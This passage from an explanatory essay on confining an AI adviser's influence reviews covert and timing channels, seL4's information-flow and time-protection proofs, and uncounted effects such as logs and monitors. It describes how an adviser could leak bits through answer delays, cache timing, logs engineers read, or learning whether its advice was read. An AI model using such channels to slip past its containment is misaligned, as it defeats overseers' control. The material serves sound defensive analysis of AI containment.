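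The adviser can also choose how long to wait before answering. Suppose it may answer only yes or no, but the reader can distinguish 1,024 delays. There are then $2\times1{,}024 = 2{,}048$ combinations of answer and delay, so a yes-or-no answer can carry 11 bits. If the adviser can also stay silent, there are 2,049 possibilities. The factor in the ratio bound rises from 2 to 2,049, although the list of permitted answers has not changed.

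A designer can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time and substituting "no" if none has arrived by then. This limits the adviser to 1 bit again, but the reader always has to wait as long as the slowest permitted answer takes.

Channels like this have been a known problem for over 50 years. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its owner. Lampson was worried about secrets, but anything that lets a program send a secret to someone also lets it influence that person, so each of his leaks is also an uncounted output. He sorted them into three kinds:

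- storage that the operating system maintains, such as files
- legitimate channels, such as the bill for using the program, which its owner has to see
- covert channels, which nobody intended for communication at all, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is

Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill would reduce what it could carry to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that getting to zero would be harder. A program's effect on the computer's workload is a noisy signal, but he pointed out that suitable coding can get information through reliably as long as the effect is not zero. For example, the switch that fails 49% of the time has a capacity of only 0.00029 bits per use, but at 1,000 uses a second it can carry about 25,000 bits a day.

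Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine everything that goes into these channels. The customer would work out the bill in advance from published prices. The program could not alter the bill but could refuse the job, which is itself a yes-or-no output. The operating system would have to make the program's visible workload match the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unneeded disk reads. The program would also have to forget everything between jobs, since otherwise it could store the customer's data until its owner next ran the program.

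A proof of the limit covers only channels that somebody has thought of. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and said his own examples were the full range he could think of. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested a less demanding alternative, limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead of closing them.

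The US Department of Defense (1985) later included figures for such limits in its criteria for secure computers. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of those criteria, classes the bandwidth of a covert channel as "high" if it exceeds 100 bits a second, because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. Channels below 1 bit a second are classed as acceptable in most settings. The guideline also recommends that systems be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits a second. It permits slow channels because some are deeply embedded in a system's design, and slowing a channel further often slows the computer for legitimate users too.

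One bit a second is about 31.5 million bits a year. At that rate, copying a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes. A covert channel of this speed would give an adviser with a 10-bit allowance another 10 bits in ten seconds. The limit may be reasonable for protecting large files, but after a year the ratio bound's factor would be $2^{31{,}536{,}000}$.

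### The seL4 proof

To ensure that `adviser()` can only return a number, a designer needs an operating system that blocks every other route. The strongest evidence that this is possible comes from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls memory and processor time and keeps programs apart). *seL4*, a 2013 paper by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, presents what they believed was the first complete machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the code of a general-purpose microkernel. The proof covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code.

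The proof assumes that every program running on the kernel is malicious, that the programs all work together, and that they know the code of the whole system. The programs run in separate partitions, and a policy specifies which partitions may send information to which others. If the theorem's assumptions hold, no sequence of instructions or kernel requests lets a program learn anything the policy forbids, through any memory or other stored state in the model.

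The property is a version of noninterference that permits indirect routes. A designer could let the adviser send information to a checker and the checker send information to the reader, while forbidding any direct flow from the adviser to the reader. If the checker runs the last four lines of the program above, the kernel's theorem shows that the checker is the only route, and counting the checker's outputs gives the limit of 9 bits. The designer needs both proofs because the kernel's theorem does not limit how much information a permitted route carries.

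Murray and colleagues also discovered channels while proving the theorem. For example, seL4 gives programs tokens that let them use an object, and it deletes the object when the last token is gone, so what happens when one program discards a token depends on whether a program in another partition still holds one. Nobody had explicitly considered this a possible leak, and some of the channels surprised people who had worked with seL4 for years. The researchers closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of every token that crosses between partitions, kept where no program can reach it, so that the last token never disappears.

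The researchers found other channels because of how the proof works. They proved the theorem for an abstract description of the kernel, then used an earlier proof that the C code does only what the description allows. Sometimes the description left open a choice whose result programs could see. The proof then failed, because the C code might have made the choice by looking at a secret, and the researchers had to make the description more detailed to complete it. This partly answers Lampson's doubt about finding every channel, because the proof could not succeed while these channels were open, so nobody had to list them in advance.

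This works only for stored state that the kernel uses. Murray and colleagues imagine moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small stores inside it). If the kernel never reads these registers and fails to clear them when it switches partitions, one program could leave data there for another. The theorem might still hold, because the model does not include them.

The proof of information-flow security took about 51 person-months, in addition to 25 person-years for the earlier proof about the C code. It assumes that the hardware behaves as modelled, that the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code are correct, that whoever sets up the system configures it properly, and that devices do not write directly to memory. The 2013 proof also assumed a correct compiler, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that this is no longer necessary on processor types for which an automatic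 tool has verified the compiled code. The same page says that the conclusion about secrets "holds only for the channels visible in the model", which do not include timing channels.

Murray and colleagues were equally open about this. Their model includes timer signals but doesn't explicitly represent how long anything takes, and they named several timing channels that certainly existed in seL4. In one, a program could delay the next program by making a request to the kernel just before its own turn ended. They thought nobody could fully eliminate timing channels on ordinary modern hardware, only make them slower.

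### How far time protection has gone

Many timing channels arise from caches, which are small, fast memories where a processor keeps recently used data. When one program uses the cache, it can push out another program's data, which slows that program down. Nothing the slowed program can read in its memory or registers has changed, so the 2013 theorem still holds. But it can learn something about the first program by timing its own work.

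In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge, Yarom and colleagues proposed that operating systems should prevent this, just as they already prevent programs from reading each other's memory. The kernel can give each partition its own part of a large cache. Smaller components have to be shared, so the kernel resets them whenever it switches partitions, then waits until a fixed time before starting the next program. The time taken by the reset could itself reveal what the last program did, and the wait hides it in the same way as releasing every answer at a fixed time.

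The group built these mechanisms into seL4 and tested them. Sison recounts in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that they worked as far as the hardware allowed, but the x86 and Arm processors that Ge evaluated had no way to reset many of the components, so the mechanisms could not close some channels. The group, Trustworthy Systems, concludes on its *Time Protection* project page that complete time protection is not possible on present hardware. Its collaborators at ETH Zurich have since added the missing features to a research processor, including an instruction that resets the shared components and waits until a set time.

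The proof is unfinished even for that processor. Sison (2026) gave an update, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, at the seL4 Summit in September. The researchers' original approach had caused more than 685 breakages in the kernel's existing proofs, so they changed it. They were still working on the proof for the abstract description and had not finished extending it to the C code.

These proofs apply to partitions that do not communicate, but an adviser has to send its message. If the sender and the receiver share memory, the receiver can affect the cache just by reading the message, and the sender can detect this from its own timing. An adviser could then learn whether anyone had read its advice, which matters if the designer is limiting what it observes. Copying the message between separate areas of memory closes the channel, but Sison reports an overhead of roughly 19 to 34% for each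 page of memory. The group is building a version that uses the new hardware but has not yet verified it.

A finished proof would still assume that the processor resets everything it should. PlanV, a company in Munich, is working on a proof that the reset instruction does this. Proofs about caches also do not cover what someone could learn by measuring the processor's power use or heat.

### Effects outside the model

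Purdue's *Noninterference*, a lecture on Goguen and Meseguer's paper, treats modelling a system as a separate step from verifying it. The person who builds the model decides what counts as an outcome and can leave out effects that matter. If an analyst records only whether the reader sorts a message into "act" or "do nothing", the analyst counts at most 1 bit of influence. But if the reader also repeats the exact message to a colleague, the adviser has up to 10 bits of influence over what the colleague does. The ratio bound's factor is then 1,024 instead of 2 for a disaster that the colleague could cause.

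Methods that compare one output with another also miss any effect that all outputs share. If running the adviser overnight uses so much electricity that a village loses power, the blackout happens whichever message the adviser sends. The adviser could still satisfy noninterference perfectly. The ratio bound would also hold, because an adviser that sent random messages would cause the same blackout.

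Information can also leave through the people who maintain the system. Engineers read logs to find faults, and a log of 10,000 characters, at 6 bits a character, can carry 60,000 bits. If the adviser's behaviour affects what the log contains, and an engineer changes a setting after reading it, the engineer has responded to an output that nobody counted. Like Lampson's bill, the log goes to people who need it for a legitimate purpose. The same problem arises when researchers examine an AI system's internal workings, because what they see depends on what the system computes. The audits that the Defense Department's guideline recommends also produce records for administrators to read. A provability oracle avoids some of this by deleting each proof after checking it, but then nobody can learn from the proofs.

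A designer can keep the log and limit what happens in response to it. Suppose an automatic monitor checks the log 1,000 times and can only shut the adviser down permanently. It can do so at any one check or not at all, which makes 1,001 possibilities, or just under 10 bits. Combined with the adviser's 1,024 messages, these raise the ratio bound's factor to about a million. A disaster with a probability of one in a billion under random output could then have a probability of up to about one in a thousand. If a person reads the log instead, the count of 1,001 no longer applies, because people remember what they have read and can act on it in other ways.
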